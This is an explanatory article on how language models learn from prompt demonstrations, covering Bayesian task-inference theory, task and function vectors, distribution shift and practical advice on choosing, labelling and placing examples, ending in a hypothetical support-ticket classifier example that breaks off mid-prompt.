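The sentences of a biography share a subject, a style and a typical order of facts. A model that can tell it is reading a biography predicts the next word better, so training on next-word prediction rewards it for identifying the kind of document. Xie and colleagues use the term *concept* for what the parts of a document have in common, including vocabulary, layout and the relation between one piece of text and the next. In a prompt, the concept is in effect the task. In their simplified picture of pretraining data, each document has one concept t, drawn with probability p(t), and every word of the document depends on t.

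A reader who doesn't know the concept makes the best prediction by averaging over all of them:

p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ p(answer | prompt, t) p(t | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the weights:

p(t | prompt) ∝ p(t) p(prompt | t)

A task gets a large weight if it was common in pretraining and if it makes the prompt probable. For n demonstrations, the second factor is roughly a product:

p(prompt | t) ≈ p(x₁ | t) p(y₁ | x₁, t) × … × p(xₙ | t) p(yₙ | xₙ, t)

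Each demonstration therefore provides two pieces of evidence, one from its input and one from its label.

### Four film reviews and two tasks

Suppose a model considers only two tasks that use the labels "positive" and "negative". In the sentiment task, the texts are reviews and the label shows the writer's opinion. In the grammar task, the texts are practice sentences and the label shows whether the sentence contains a negation. The grammar task is nine times as common in the pretraining data, so the odds for sentiment start at 1:9.

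The prompt has four labelled film reviews, and each is three times as likely to appear in the sentiment task as in the grammar task. The odds become

(1/9) × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81/9 = 9

or 9:1 in favour of sentiment. The labels leave these odds alone if they fit both tasks equally well. "A tender, funny film with a perfect last scene" is positive either way, and "Two hours of shouting and no plot" is negative either way.

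Now take the query "I couldn't stop laughing", which is positive in sentiment and negative in grammar. If each task gives its own answer a probability of 0.9, the average for "positive" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the four inputs had been news sentences, equally likely under both tasks, the odds would have stayed at 1:9 and "positive" would get 0.18. (The query's own text is evidence too, which this sum ignores.)

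The example reproduces the main results of Min and colleagues, in which relevant inputs with random labels gave most of the benefit of correct demonstrations and unrelated inputs lost much of it. But it assumes that each label is as probable under one task as under the other. Wrong labels can satisfy this assumption. "Negative" after "A tender, funny film" fits both tasks equally badly, so it doesn't favor either.

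The premise fails once the model also considers a task that the wrong labels fit better. For example, it might consider a flipped sentiment task, with the same reviews and the opposite labels, that is 1,000 times rarer than ordinary sentiment. The inputs are the same in both tasks, so only the labels provide evidence about which one it is. A wrong label favours the flipped task by 0.9/0.1, or 9:1, and a correct label favours the ordinary task by the same ratio. If two of the four labels are wrong, the evidence cancels. If all four are wrong, the evidence favours the flipped task by 9⁴ = 6,561 to 1, which outweighs the 1,000:1 prior and makes the flipped task about 6.6 times as likely. A Bayesian reader could therefore ignore random labels and still follow consistently flipped ones.

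The labels cancel out exactly only when half of them are wrong. Among 16 random labels, ten or more are wrong in about 23% of prompts, enough for the flipped task to win in this example. The explanation fits Min and colleagues' small losses only if models give each label less weight than this or assign flipped rules a much lower prior probability. If the odds against a flipped rule were a million to one, the flipped task would win in only 4% of prompts.

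A task whose labels follow no rule would be a harder problem for this explanation, because random labels are more likely under such a task than under the sentiment task. One right and one wrong label have a joint probability of 0.25 under the no-rule task and 0.09 under the sentiment task. The explanation works only if documents with random labels are very rare in pretraining text, which is plausible.

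This explanation also predicts that labels should matter most on tasks whose input-label mapping is rare in pretraining data. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, a model can do without that mapping in the prompt only if the mapping appeared in its pretraining data. Random labels hurt GPT-NeoX much more on TREC than on film reviews, which fits this prediction, since few web pages use TREC's categories.

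### What the theorem requires

Xie and colleagues prove that a model's top answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. The proof assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly and that the right task is one of the concepts in it. The prompt must also have more than zero probability under the right task. Otherwise the model gives that task a probability of zero, which no further evidence can raise.

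The remaining condition concerns noise. Prompts jump from one unrelated example to the next, which documents rarely do, and these jumps can mislead a reader about the task. For every rival task, the evidence inside an example has to outweigh the error that the jumps cause:

Σⱼ KLⱼ > ε_start + ε_delim

Here j runs over the tokens of one example, and KLⱼ measures how differently the right task and the rival predict token j. The two ε terms bound the errors at the start of an example and at the separator. Longer examples add only to the left side, so they make the task easier to identify. Most of their tokens belong to the input.

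To test this, the researchers built GINC, a synthetic language with five concepts, and pretrained small networks on 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the pretraining data had only one concept or contained all possible token transitions at random. The model seems to need pretraining that requires it to tell concepts apart.

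With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples, transformers with 4, 12 and 16 layers scored 60.2%, 81.2% and 84.7%. LSTMs, an older kind of network that keeps a running summary and has no attention heads, scored 95.8%, so their performance can't come from a vote that attention heads compute. A theory that depends only on the pretraining distribution also doesn't explain why the 16-layer transformer did better in context than the 12-layer one, since both predicted held-out pretraining text equally well.

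The networks also failed on prompts from concepts outside the five. This is a problem for the account as a description of large models, because GPT-3 could learn to label vegetables as sports. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests that a concept may consist of separable parts, so a model can combine familiar categories with a familiar operation such as swapping labels. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because with enough parts almost any rule can be built from known ones.

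The same post cites a finding by Razeghi and colleagues as support. GPT-J did better on arithmetic with numbers that appeared more often in its pretraining data, even when the prompt had "3 # 4" in place of "3 times 4". But the correlation isn't specific evidence of task inference, because a model might simply remember more calculations with common numbers.

Real prompts have few demonstrations, whereas the theorem describes the limit of infinitely many. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into two parts. The Bayes gap is the difference between the model and the ideal Bayesian predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that remains after reading the prompt. This uncertainty doesn't depend on the model and shrinks as the prompt gets longer, so with few demonstrations even a model that matches the ideal predictor makes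 mistakes.

### Task vectors and function vectors

If a model settles on a task, its hidden states should contain a record of the task that doesn't depend on the query. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for one with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the right answer is "Yellow". They replaced the query with an unrelated word, such as "Plum", and saved the last arrow's hidden state at a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the arrow's hidden state at that layer with the saved vector.

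The saved vector contains nothing about corn, and the new run has no access to the apple or the lime. Yet across 18 simple tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Without the vector, accuracy on the bare query was 10 to 20%.

They also transplanted a vector into a prompt that still had demonstrations of a different task. In one test, the demonstrations put verbs into the past tense and the vector came from prompts that turn verbs into their "-ing" form. The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it performed the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. The vector mostly determined the task, even though the layers after the transplant still had access to the demonstrations.

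Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to particular attention heads. They shuffled the outputs in a prompt so that the pairs no longer showed the task, replaced the output of one head with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J they added up the average outputs of the ten heads that helped most. The sum is the function vector for that task, and the researchers added it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the network. These are the accuracies over six tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals and French translations:

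| Model | Shuffled outputs | Shuffled, with vector | No demonstrations | None, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued text of the form "The word X means", it produced the antonym of X 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

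The table includes only queries that the model answers correctly after ten intact demonstrations, so ordinary prompting would score close to 100%. GPT-J scored 61 points lower than that when the outputs were shuffled, and kept only about a third of its gain from demonstrations. Min and colleagues' models lost far less, but they chose from a short list of answers. In this test the answer can be any word, and capitals listed beside the wrong countries only hint at the task.

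These vectors behave much as representations of an inferred task should. According to *From Compression to Expression* (2025), adding demonstrations makes the vectors for one task scatter less and moves the vectors for different tasks further apart. A Bayesian reader's weights over possible tasks would also become more concentrated. However, the experiments mostly use tasks that the models know from pretraining, so the vectors may only trigger existing abilities. The experiments also don't establish how the network computes the vectors. Blending the demonstrations could have the same effect without any inference over tasks.

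Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that the task vector works like a single demonstration made from a weighted sum of the real ones. This would limit the tasks it can represent. In their simplified network, one demonstration with input u and output v gives the rule W = v uᵀ, so every output is a multiple of v. To turn x into y and also y back into x, both x and y would have to be multiples of v, which works only if y = x or y = −x.

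They therefore gave Llama-7B tasks that run both ways, such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the model has to switch the case of each letter. Ordinary prompting with ten demonstrations scored 100%, and the task vector scored 55%. The vector usually produced the right letter but couldn't choose the case, though it scored 91% and 99% when the two directions were tested separately. On switching between singular and plural, ordinary prompting scored 76% and the vector 51%. The vector did well on copying letters (98%) and fairly well on antonyms (73%, against 83% for ordinary prompting), which resemble y = x and y = −x. For two-way rules, a model uses something in the prompt beyond one summary vector, perhaps by attending to the demonstrations again in later layers.

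### Models held to the wrong task

In Xie and colleagues' account, each document has one task. If the demonstrations follow one rule and the query another, a model that infers a single task from the whole prompt will confidently apply the wrong rule to the query. Researchers can study this mistake by training a small network from scratch, which lets them control everything it has seen.

Lee (2025), in *Prior Forgetting and In-Context Overfitting*, used linear regression, where the task is a list of weights and the answer is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. The demonstrations have weights w = μ + a and the query has weights w_q = μ + b. The shared part μ is what all tasks have in common, while a and b are separate random deviations. In a transformer that Lee simplified to two parameters, the estimate of the query's weights is proportional to

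mμ + cw

where m is the strength of the network's memory of past tasks and c is the strength of its reliance on the demonstrations. Lee identifies m with task recognition and c with task learning.

During pretraining the query always had the same weights as the demonstrations, so b = a. If m + c = 1, the estimate is μ + ca and its error is (1 − c)a, so the network does best with c = 1 and m = 0. At test time Lee drew the query's weights separately, so the error becomes b − ca, and its average square is proportional to 1 + c². A network that relies entirely on the demonstrations (c = 1) therefore has twice the average squared error of one that ignores them and uses μ (c = 0).

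In Lee's experiments, the strengths c and m both grew at first, but later in training c kept growing while m shrank to zero. The error on matched prompts fell throughout training, while the error on mismatched prompts fell and then rose. A practical transformer showed the same pattern. This is consistent with Bayesian inference, because a model trained only on demonstrations that match the query should rely on them.

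Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, changed the task partway through the prompt. Their 12-layer transformers saw up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and then a quadratic query:

linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²) / √3

Two quadratic examples are normally enough to work out the two weights, and when no linear examples came first, the error was almost always close to zero after more than two. When linear examples did come first, the error was higher the more of them there were. Each further quadratic example lowered the error, but by less than the one before. The networks evidently didn't ignore the linear examples, although a reader who noticed the switch could have done so.

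The order of training also mattered. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest when the examples switched from linear to quadratic. They did much worse on the reverse switch, probably because they had partly forgotten linear functions. Networks trained on the two in random order recovered least from the linear examples. None of the networks had been trained on sequences in which the task changed, and Rød and colleagues warn against reading the results as measurements of large language models.

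Pretrained models at least sometimes handle a change of rule. In Matsutani and colleagues' fruit puzzles, solved examples with different maps improved the answers, but the query came with a walk through its own map. A film review on its own gives no such clue about which rule applies.

### When the prompt is unlike the pretraining text

Demonstrations and query can agree perfectly in a prompt that resembles nothing in the pretraining data. The bound that Tong and colleagues prove treats this gap and the ambiguity of the demonstrations together:

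loss on the test prompt ≤ O(κ^(L²)) × (largest loss on pretraining prompts)

κ is greater than 1 and grows with the distance between the test prompt and the pretraining prompts. L measures how sharply the loss can change on the way from one to the other, and it is large when the demonstrations don't settle the task. With κ = 2, the factor is 2 for L = 1 and 512 for L = 3. An unusual prompt is thus a much bigger risk if its examples are also ambiguous.

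One illustration is the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Tokyo and Paris are both capitals and largest cities, so the answer could be Washington or New York, and changing one demonstration could switch it. Demonstrations such as "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals. In Bayesian terms, Tokyo and Paris don't change the odds between the two tasks that the model learned in pretraining, while Sydney shifts them sharply toward the largest-city task.

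The bound is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for making predictions, because its proof uses a straight line from one prompt to another. Such a line makes sense between points in a continuous space but not between strings of words.

Tong and colleagues also prove that the influence of the prompt's wording shrinks at least exponentially as demonstrations are added, unless different demonstrations come with different wrong instructions. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tests both cases with Qwen3-235B on three-digit addition. Some prompts had "×" in every demonstration but gave the sum as the answer. The probability of the right digits was at first very sensitive to each additional demonstration, then less so as the examples identified the task as addition. In other prompts, a wrong symbol was drawn separately for each demonstration, which is the exception to Tong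 and colleagues' result.

Pretraining can affect how well a model handles unusual prompts. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, find a trade-off in theory and in experiments on numerical sequences. If extreme tasks are fairly common in the pretraining data, the model picks the right task more reliably under a shift, but it generalises worse when there is little training data. Making extreme tasks more common would be like giving rare tasks a larger prior in the worked example.

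Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, adjust the attention temperature, the number that divides attention scores before they become weights. A low temperature concentrates attention on a few tokens, much as a narrow bandwidth concentrates the vote on a few demonstrations. They derive the best temperature for a given shift in linear regression, and changing the temperature also improved GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on question answering with noisy demonstrations.

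Min and colleagues suggested that inputs from the right source help because they make the task more like ordinary language modelling. Xie and colleagues' condition allows for this, since a more natural prompt has less noise, but it also allows such inputs to help by giving evidence about the task. The random news sentences in Min and colleagues' experiment made the prompt less natural and also gave less evidence about the task, so the drop in scores is consistent with either explanation.

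Qiu and colleagues came closer to testing this with neutral facts. A prompt that labels "The sun rises in the east" as positive is as odd as one with random news, but theirs named the task in an instruction after every sentence. Most of their models lost little or no performance. This suggests that missing evidence about the task did more damage in the earlier experiment than odd text did, though Qiu and colleagues' models were also newer and mostly instruction-tuned, so they had seen many artificial prompts. An odd prompt can by itself harm small models' performance. In one version of GINC, a few examples lowered accuracy below the zero-shot score before further examples raised it again.

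### Where the two explanations disagree

The vote and the inferred task are closer relatives than they look, because Han and colleagues derived the vote as an approximation to the same ideal reader. They still make different predictions for prompts of ordinary length:

| Test | Weighted vote | Inferred task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, familiar task | about chance | small loss | GPT-NeoX lost 3 points on SST-2 |
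| Right answer absent from the demonstrations | can't produce it | can produce it | models give new capitals, colours and antonyms |
| Task vector in place of the demonstrations | nothing to vote on | still works | 80–90% of normal accuracy |
| Nearest examples instead of random ones | helps | no help once the task is clear | large gains in semantic parsing, few in long prompts |
| Wrong label on a copy of the query | copies it | mostly outvoted by the other evidence | depends on model size and familiarity |

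The clearest evidence against the vote as a general explanation is that models can give answers that no demonstration contains. A vote between "Red" and "Green" can't produce "Yellow". Yin and Steinhardt also found that function-vector heads contribute more than induction heads in larger models, which is further evidence against the vote.

Task inference has trouble explaining why retrieving similar demonstrations helps. If all the examples in a pool show the same task, any handful should identify it about as well as the nearest ones do. Yet Golchin and colleagues found that on TREC, which has 50 question types, the nearest examples still outperformed random ones with 200 demonstrations in the prompt. One possible reply is that a pool contains many narrow tasks, such as adding a meeting or finding someone's manager, and the nearest examples identify the right one. This is reasonable for semantic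 parsing, but if every small group of similar queries counts as a separate task, inferring the task is no different from weighting examples by similarity.

The copied-query test distinguishes the two explanations most directly, because it changes almost nothing except which demonstration has a wrong label. If the model infers the task from the whole prompt, one wrong label among correct ones is weak evidence wherever it appears. If the demonstrations vote on the answer, a wrong label matters most when it belongs to the demonstration closest to the query. Zhao and colleagues' larger models behaved as if they were inferring the task when they recognised it and as if they were taking a vote when they didn't.

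## Choosing demonstrations for current models

When the larger models in Zhao and colleagues' experiments recognised a task, they mostly answered from what they had learned in pretraining, even if a demonstration much like the query had a wrong label. Newer models recognise more tasks and follow written instructions better, so demonstrations have less to add. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, demonstrations gave no gain on some tasks and a large gain on others, so a prompt writer has to decide whether to include any before choosing which ones.

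### Maths problems with worked solutions

A demonstration for a maths problem usually includes a worked solution, so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. Asking for step-by-step reasoning can have the same effect without any demonstrations. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared prompts that only asked for step-by-step reasoning with prompts that also included worked examples, usually eight. They tested instruction-tuned open models, including Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on the 1,319 word problems of GSM8K and 5,000 harder competition problems from the MATH set.

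Cheng and colleagues found that zero-shot prompts did best on GSM8K when they scored the answer that the prompt told the models to put in a box. Common scoring scripts instead take the last number in a response, so they marked some correct zero-shot responses wrong. Examples raised scores under those scripts mainly by leading the models to write answers that the scripts could read.

They then used the corrected scoring for every prompt and tried seven ways of choosing the examples, including random choice and similarity to the query. Hardly any beat the zero-shot prompt. The few gains on GSM8K were about 0.2 points, and on MATH nearly every set of examples lowered the score. Examples with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better than those with the standard solutions but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt.

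How much a model gained from the examples depended on its generation as well as its size. Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, gained clearly, while the newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without examples. Llama-3.2-1B, which is also newer but very small, gained from them too.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" hardly affected the 72-billion-parameter model, which supports this. Their error counts for Llama-3.1-8B fit the conclusion less well. That model got 183 GSM8K problems wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of those problems were the same. Adding examples therefore changed the result on 183 problems, about one in seven, correcting 92 answers and making 91 wrong. Some of these changes may be arbitrary, because any change to a prompt can alter the steps of a long calculation.

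### News topics, court decisions and images

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, gave 12 open models two tasks in Ukrainian: sorting 204 news texts into seven topics and 196 court decisions into seven outcomes. Two models gave unusable answers. Among the other ten, demonstrations raised accuracy by an average of 24 points on the news texts and 3.4 points on the court decisions, where eight models gained and two did slightly worse. Only two of those eight gains were statistically significant.

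The demonstrations probably helped on news largely by showing the model what form its answers should take. Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without demonstrations, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven topics, and 54.4% with them. A model that scores below chance is more likely to be giving the wrong kind of answer than to be misreading the news. The legal gain may be small because the demonstrations were too short. Court decisions in this set typically have 5,000 to 30,000 characters, but Ovcharov cut each legal demonstration to 300 so that the prompts would fit the smaller models, which may have removed whatever decided the case.

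Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse with demonstrations on both tasks. One might suppose that demonstrations do harm by pushing a model's hidden states away from the right answer, so Ovcharov measured how far they moved. But a few-shot prompt was five to eight times as long as a zero-shot one, and length alone moves the hidden states. As a control, he replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length and subtracted:

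shift due to content = d(zero-shot, few-shot) − d(zero-shot, random text)

Here d is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the position where the model gives its answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the first distance was 0.319 and the second 0.252, so about four fifths of the movement came from the longer prompt. For IBM's Granite 8B, which gained 23.5 points on news, the distances were 0.610 and 0.087.

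Across the ten models, the total shift had a correlation of only 0.20 with the gain on news. The shift due to content had a rank correlation of 0.65 with that gain, or 0.50 without Granite. This suggests that models benefit more when the demonstrations' content changes their hidden states more. However, ten models is a small sample, and random text differs from real examples in more than content.

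Ovcharov also stopped Llama's final token from attending to the demonstrations. Accuracy on the 204 news texts rose from 55.9% (114 correct) to 59.3% (121 correct), compared with 58.3% (119 correct) for zero-shot, and he concludes that the demonstrations were actively harming the model. Seven more correct answers is weak evidence of harm, and two more than zero-shot is no evidence of an improvement. The test also used only one model, quantized to 4 bits per weight to save memory, and the quantization itself may have caused the problem.

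Results with images resemble those for maths. In *FEWMMBENCH*, Dogan, Kesen and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open vision-language models with up to 9 billion weights on nine kinds of task, such as counting objects and judging their positions. Instruction-tuned models gained little from four or eight demonstrations and sometimes got worse, while some base models gained more than 10 points. Demonstrations similar to the query did no better than random ones, and eight did no better than four. Adding written reasoning to the demonstrations lowered every model's score, perhaps partly because a 7-billion-weight model wrote the reasoning, sometimes after being shown the correct answer.

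By contrast, demonstrations raised the largest Qwen3-VL model's score by 27 points on images edited to contradict its expectations. That model is far larger than any that Dogan and colleagues tested, and the edited images caused errors that the demonstrations could correct.

The choice of examples in a prompt can matter as much as their number. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested open models on extracting fields such as dates and totals from scanned forms and receipts. In the few-shot tests, two models with 7 and 8 billion weights received one to three demonstrations. Accuracy did not rise steadily with more demonstrations, and it depended heavily on which documents served as examples. Some of the tests used clean text in the demonstrations and text with scanning errors in the query, a mismatch that is common in practice.

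### What developers recommend

Google and Anthropic give different advice on examples. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, which covers Gemini 3, recommends always including a few and warns that too many can make the model overfit to them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. A June 2026 version of that guide suggested three to five examples, and Anthropic also proposed asking Claude to check them for relevance and diversity.

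OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* also recommends examples with diverse inputs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* is more sparing and advises keeping examples when they express a product requirement or correct a measured weakness. It reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut the number of tokens by 41–66%. Those figures don't isolate the effect of the examples, because the advice also covers repeated instructions and tool descriptions. The prompting advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* does not mention demonstrations.

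None of the guides reports the effect of demonstrations alone, and the experiments above used open models much weaker than the ones the guides describe. Anthropic says that worked examples influence how Claude reasons about similar problems. Cheng and colleagues' results would not suggest this, but they did not test Claude or any model as strong, so anyone using such a model has to test the effect of demonstrations on their own task.

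OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5.6 works well for choosing demonstrations. You start with a prompt that works, remove one group of examples or instructions, and rerun the same tests.

### Inputs, labels and format

Demonstrations should have inputs from the same source as the queries. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, mismatched inputs lowered some models' scores by more than 30 points. Anthropic likewise advises that examples closely mirror the actual use, and that they vary enough to keep Claude from picking up unintended patterns. Variety matters even when the source is right, because if every complaint in a prompt is long and every compliment short, the model may classify new inputs by length. Mismatched inputs lowered large recent models' scores only slightly in most tests, and in others a few matching examples recovered much of the loss. It is therefore worth trying to collect five or ten examples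 from the right source before concluding that none are available.

The demonstrations should also cover the permitted labels in roughly the proportions expected among the queries. Models tend to favour labels that are common in the prompt, and *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* points out that skewed examples are hard to avoid in industry, where people often have access to only some sources of data. The case for realistic proportions over equal ones is partly an inference that if a model leans toward the proportions it sees, it should see the true ones. A rare label still needs at least one example or a mention in the instructions, even if adding an example makes its share of the prompt too large.

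Developers can now get part of what demonstrations used to supply in other ways. Anthropic recommends that developers who use Claude to classify text define a field that accepts only the valid labels. This guarantees a permitted label, which is a large part of what demonstrations with random labels gave Min and colleagues' models, but it doesn't show the model where one category ends and the next begins.

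The restriction also replaces the comparison of permitted labels' probabilities that many of the earlier experiments used. GPT-6.2 no longer returns token probabilities, so a developer can't score its answers that way.

The choice of format matters less than using it consistently. The examples and the query should have the same field names, separators and order, because mismatched layouts lowered the scores of the models Shivagunde and colleagues tested by many points. Google also recommends consistent formatting, including XML tags, white space and line breaks. Anthropic recommends putting each example inside tags that separate it from the instructions. In current chat models, formatting may matter mostly for avoiding confusion, since the large losses from small layout changes were found in older models.

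### Where the demonstrations go

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested the same five demonstrations in four positions. A chat model usually receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's general instructions, and then a user message, which contains the query. They placed the demonstrations at the start or end of either one. At the end of the user message, the demonstrations come after the query. The experiments covered eight tasks and ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

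Putting the demonstrations at the start of the system prompt gave the most accurate and stable results overall, with gains of up to 6 points. Putting them after the query changed more than 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. The paper reports swings of up to 20 points in one place and up to 50 in another, so its largest figures need some caution.

Larger models were usually less sensitive to the position of the demonstrations. In natural language inference, moving the demonstrations from the start of the user message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the answers from a 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model and under 10% of those from the 70-billion version. The best position also varied by model and task. For sorting news by topic, the smaller model did best with the demonstrations at the start of the system prompt and the larger with them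 at its end. On GSM8K, the 70-billion model did better with them after the query. A sensible default is to put them before the query and test one alternative.

Demonstrations can end up after the query in GPT-6.2 without the developer noticing. OpenAI's interface has a separate field for instructions, and starting with GPT-6.2, it adds the text in that field after the input. A developer who keeps demonstrations there and switches to GPT-6.2 will therefore place them in the position that changed the most answers in Cobbina and Zhou's tests. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 is sensitive to this position, but developers can easily avoid it by putting demonstrations in a developer message at the start of the input, where OpenAI recommends putting reusable instructions.

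Putting fixed demonstrations first also saves money, because OpenAI charges less for text at the start of a prompt that it has recently processed and stored. Demonstrations that a search chooses for each query should follow the fixed instructions, because text after them doesn't get this discount.

### When to pay for correct labels

Correct labels are worth the effort when the categories are specific to the organisation rather than common knowledge, since random labels did far more harm on TREC's question types than on film reviews. They are also worth it when a search picks the demonstrations, because in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models doing unfamiliar tasks often copied a wrong label from a demonstration similar to the query.

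Consistent labelling mistakes deserve more attention than scattered ones, because larger models follow a consistent false rule more readily than small ones do. Such a rule is more likely to come from an outdated labelling guide than from careless work. Min and colleagues suggested attaching random labels to unlabelled inputs, but they based this on experiments with models from 2022 or earlier.

A simple check is to shuffle the labels among the demonstrations and rerun the test. If accuracy hardly changes, the model isn't getting its rule from those labels, and labelling the demonstrations more carefully would probably add little. Money for labelling is then better spent on the test set, which needs correct labels in any case.

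### When to retrieve neighbours

Searching for demonstrations similar to each query, as KATE does, helps most when the prompt has few examples and the task has many categories or an unfamiliar output language. It helps little in long prompts and can hurt on hard reasoning problems. The gain also varies across ordinary classification tasks. In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B eight demonstrations on seven datasets. The nearest examples averaged 81.6%, compared with 76.3% for random ones. Half of that gain came from one dataset, where the model had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. On two sentiment datasets the gain was under a point.

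Jiang and colleagues propose a further step. Similar texts can have different labels, and an ambiguous text may need ambiguous examples. They first train a small classifier, RoBERTa, on the labelled pool, and it gives every text a probability for each label. For each query, they find the 30 most similar examples and rank them again by

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × (1 − D)

where D measures how far the label probabilities of the query and the example are apart:

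D = ½ Σ_c p(c) log₂[p(c)/m(c)] + ½ Σ_c q(c) log₂[q(c)/m(c)]

Here p(c) and q(c) are the probabilities of label c for the query and the example, and m(c) is their average. D is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same and 1 when no label has a nonzero probability in both. The researchers set α to 0.5 and keep the eight best examples.

Suppose the classifier gives a lukewarm film review a probability of 0.6 of being positive. One candidate example is a rave with a similarity of 0.85 and a probability of 0.95. Its D is 0.14, so its score is 0.425 + 0.43 = 0.855. Another candidate has a similarity of 0.80 but the same probability as the query, 0.6. Its D is 0 and its score is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, so the method ranks it higher.

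The new method raised the average over the seven datasets from 81.6% to 84.0%. The largest improvements were on sentiment in five grades, from 50.2% to 54.3%, and on natural language inference, from 80.0% to 83.5%. The evidence for small improvements is weaker because the baseline score varies within the paper. On ordinary film-review sentiment, plain similarity search scored 96.05% in the main results but 94.07% in a later comparison, and the new method's gain was 0.4 points in the first and 2.4 in the second.

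The method also worked when the examples and queries came from different domains. Jiang and colleagues took the examples from one of three datasets (film reviews, customer reviews and subjective or objective sentences) and the queries from another. Their method beat two other ways of re-ranking similar examples by an average of 3.2 and 4.4 points. Only the pairing of film and customer reviews tests a shift in inputs alone, because the third dataset has different labels. Someone with labels from only one domain would also have to train the small classifier on that domain, and its probabilities for the new inputs could be wrong because its training data, like the demonstrations, would come from a different domain.

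Their results raise a more basic doubt about retrieval when labels are plentiful. On four of the datasets, the small classifier DeBERTa averaged 86.7% by itself, while language models of 2 to 4 billion weights averaged about 80% with demonstrations chosen with DeBERTa's help. Most of the gap came from the five-grade sentiment task, and a stronger language model might close it. Still, if several thousand labelled examples from the right source are available, it makes sense to test a small trained classifier before building a search for demonstrations.

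### Words in place of demonstrations

If a model already does well without demonstrations, mismatched ones can only lower its accuracy, as the edited film reviews did for Llama-2-7B. In that case it is better to drop the demonstrations and describe the queries in words, which worked about as well as matched demonstrations in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*.

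A written description works when the writer knows what the new inputs look like and can state the labelling rule. Some rules, such as what counts as "urgent" at a help desk, are hard to state, and a handful of real cases may convey them better than a paragraph does. The study also covered only text classification, so it does not show that a description can replace demonstrations when the output is a command language such as MTOP's, which GPT-Neo had to pick up from well-chosen examples.

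### A ticket classifier for a new product

A hypothetical company has sold a wifi router for years, and its staff have sorted thousands of router tickets into four categories: setup, fault, billing and returns. The company now also sells a video doorbell and wants a language model to sort the doorbell tickets, but all its labelled tickets are about the router.

Doorbell customers write about chimes, cameras and visitors, so their tickets differ from router tickets, which is an input shift. The rule for labeling tickets may differ too, which is a mapping shift. For example, the router team files "It won't connect to the wifi" under fault because providing wifi is the router's job, while the doorbell team files the same sentence under setup because the customer usually has to re-enter a password. This difference can't be detected from the ticket alone.

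The company can look for a mapping shift before it runs any model by having two members of the doorbell team each label the same 100 router tickets without seeing the old labels. Suppose they disagree with each other on 6 tickets, and each disagrees with the old labels on about 18. The tickets are the same, so a difference in inputs can't explain the extra 12 disagreements, and the two teams are probably using different rules. This check covers only the situations that router customers write about, so the router team should also label some doorbell tickets.

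Next, the doorbell team labels 200 recent doorbell tickets for the test set the company needs, and never uses them as demonstrations. It labels 16 others to use as demonstrations. If it expects about 45% of tickets to be about setup, 35% faults, 12% billing and 8% returns, it can roughly match those shares with 7, 6, 2 and 1 tickets.

Six prompts are worth comparing:

| Prompt | Instructions | Demonstrations |
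|---|---|---|
| 1 | category names | none |
| 2 | category names, doorbell rule, description of the tickets | none |
| 3 | category names | 16 router tickets, router team's labels |
| 4 | category names | the same router tickets, doorbell team's labels |
| 5 | category names | 16 doorbell tickets, router team's labels |
| 6 | category names | the same doorbell tickets, doorbell team's labels |

Prompt 2 might look like this:

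```
Sort the support ticket into one category: setup, fault, billing or returns.

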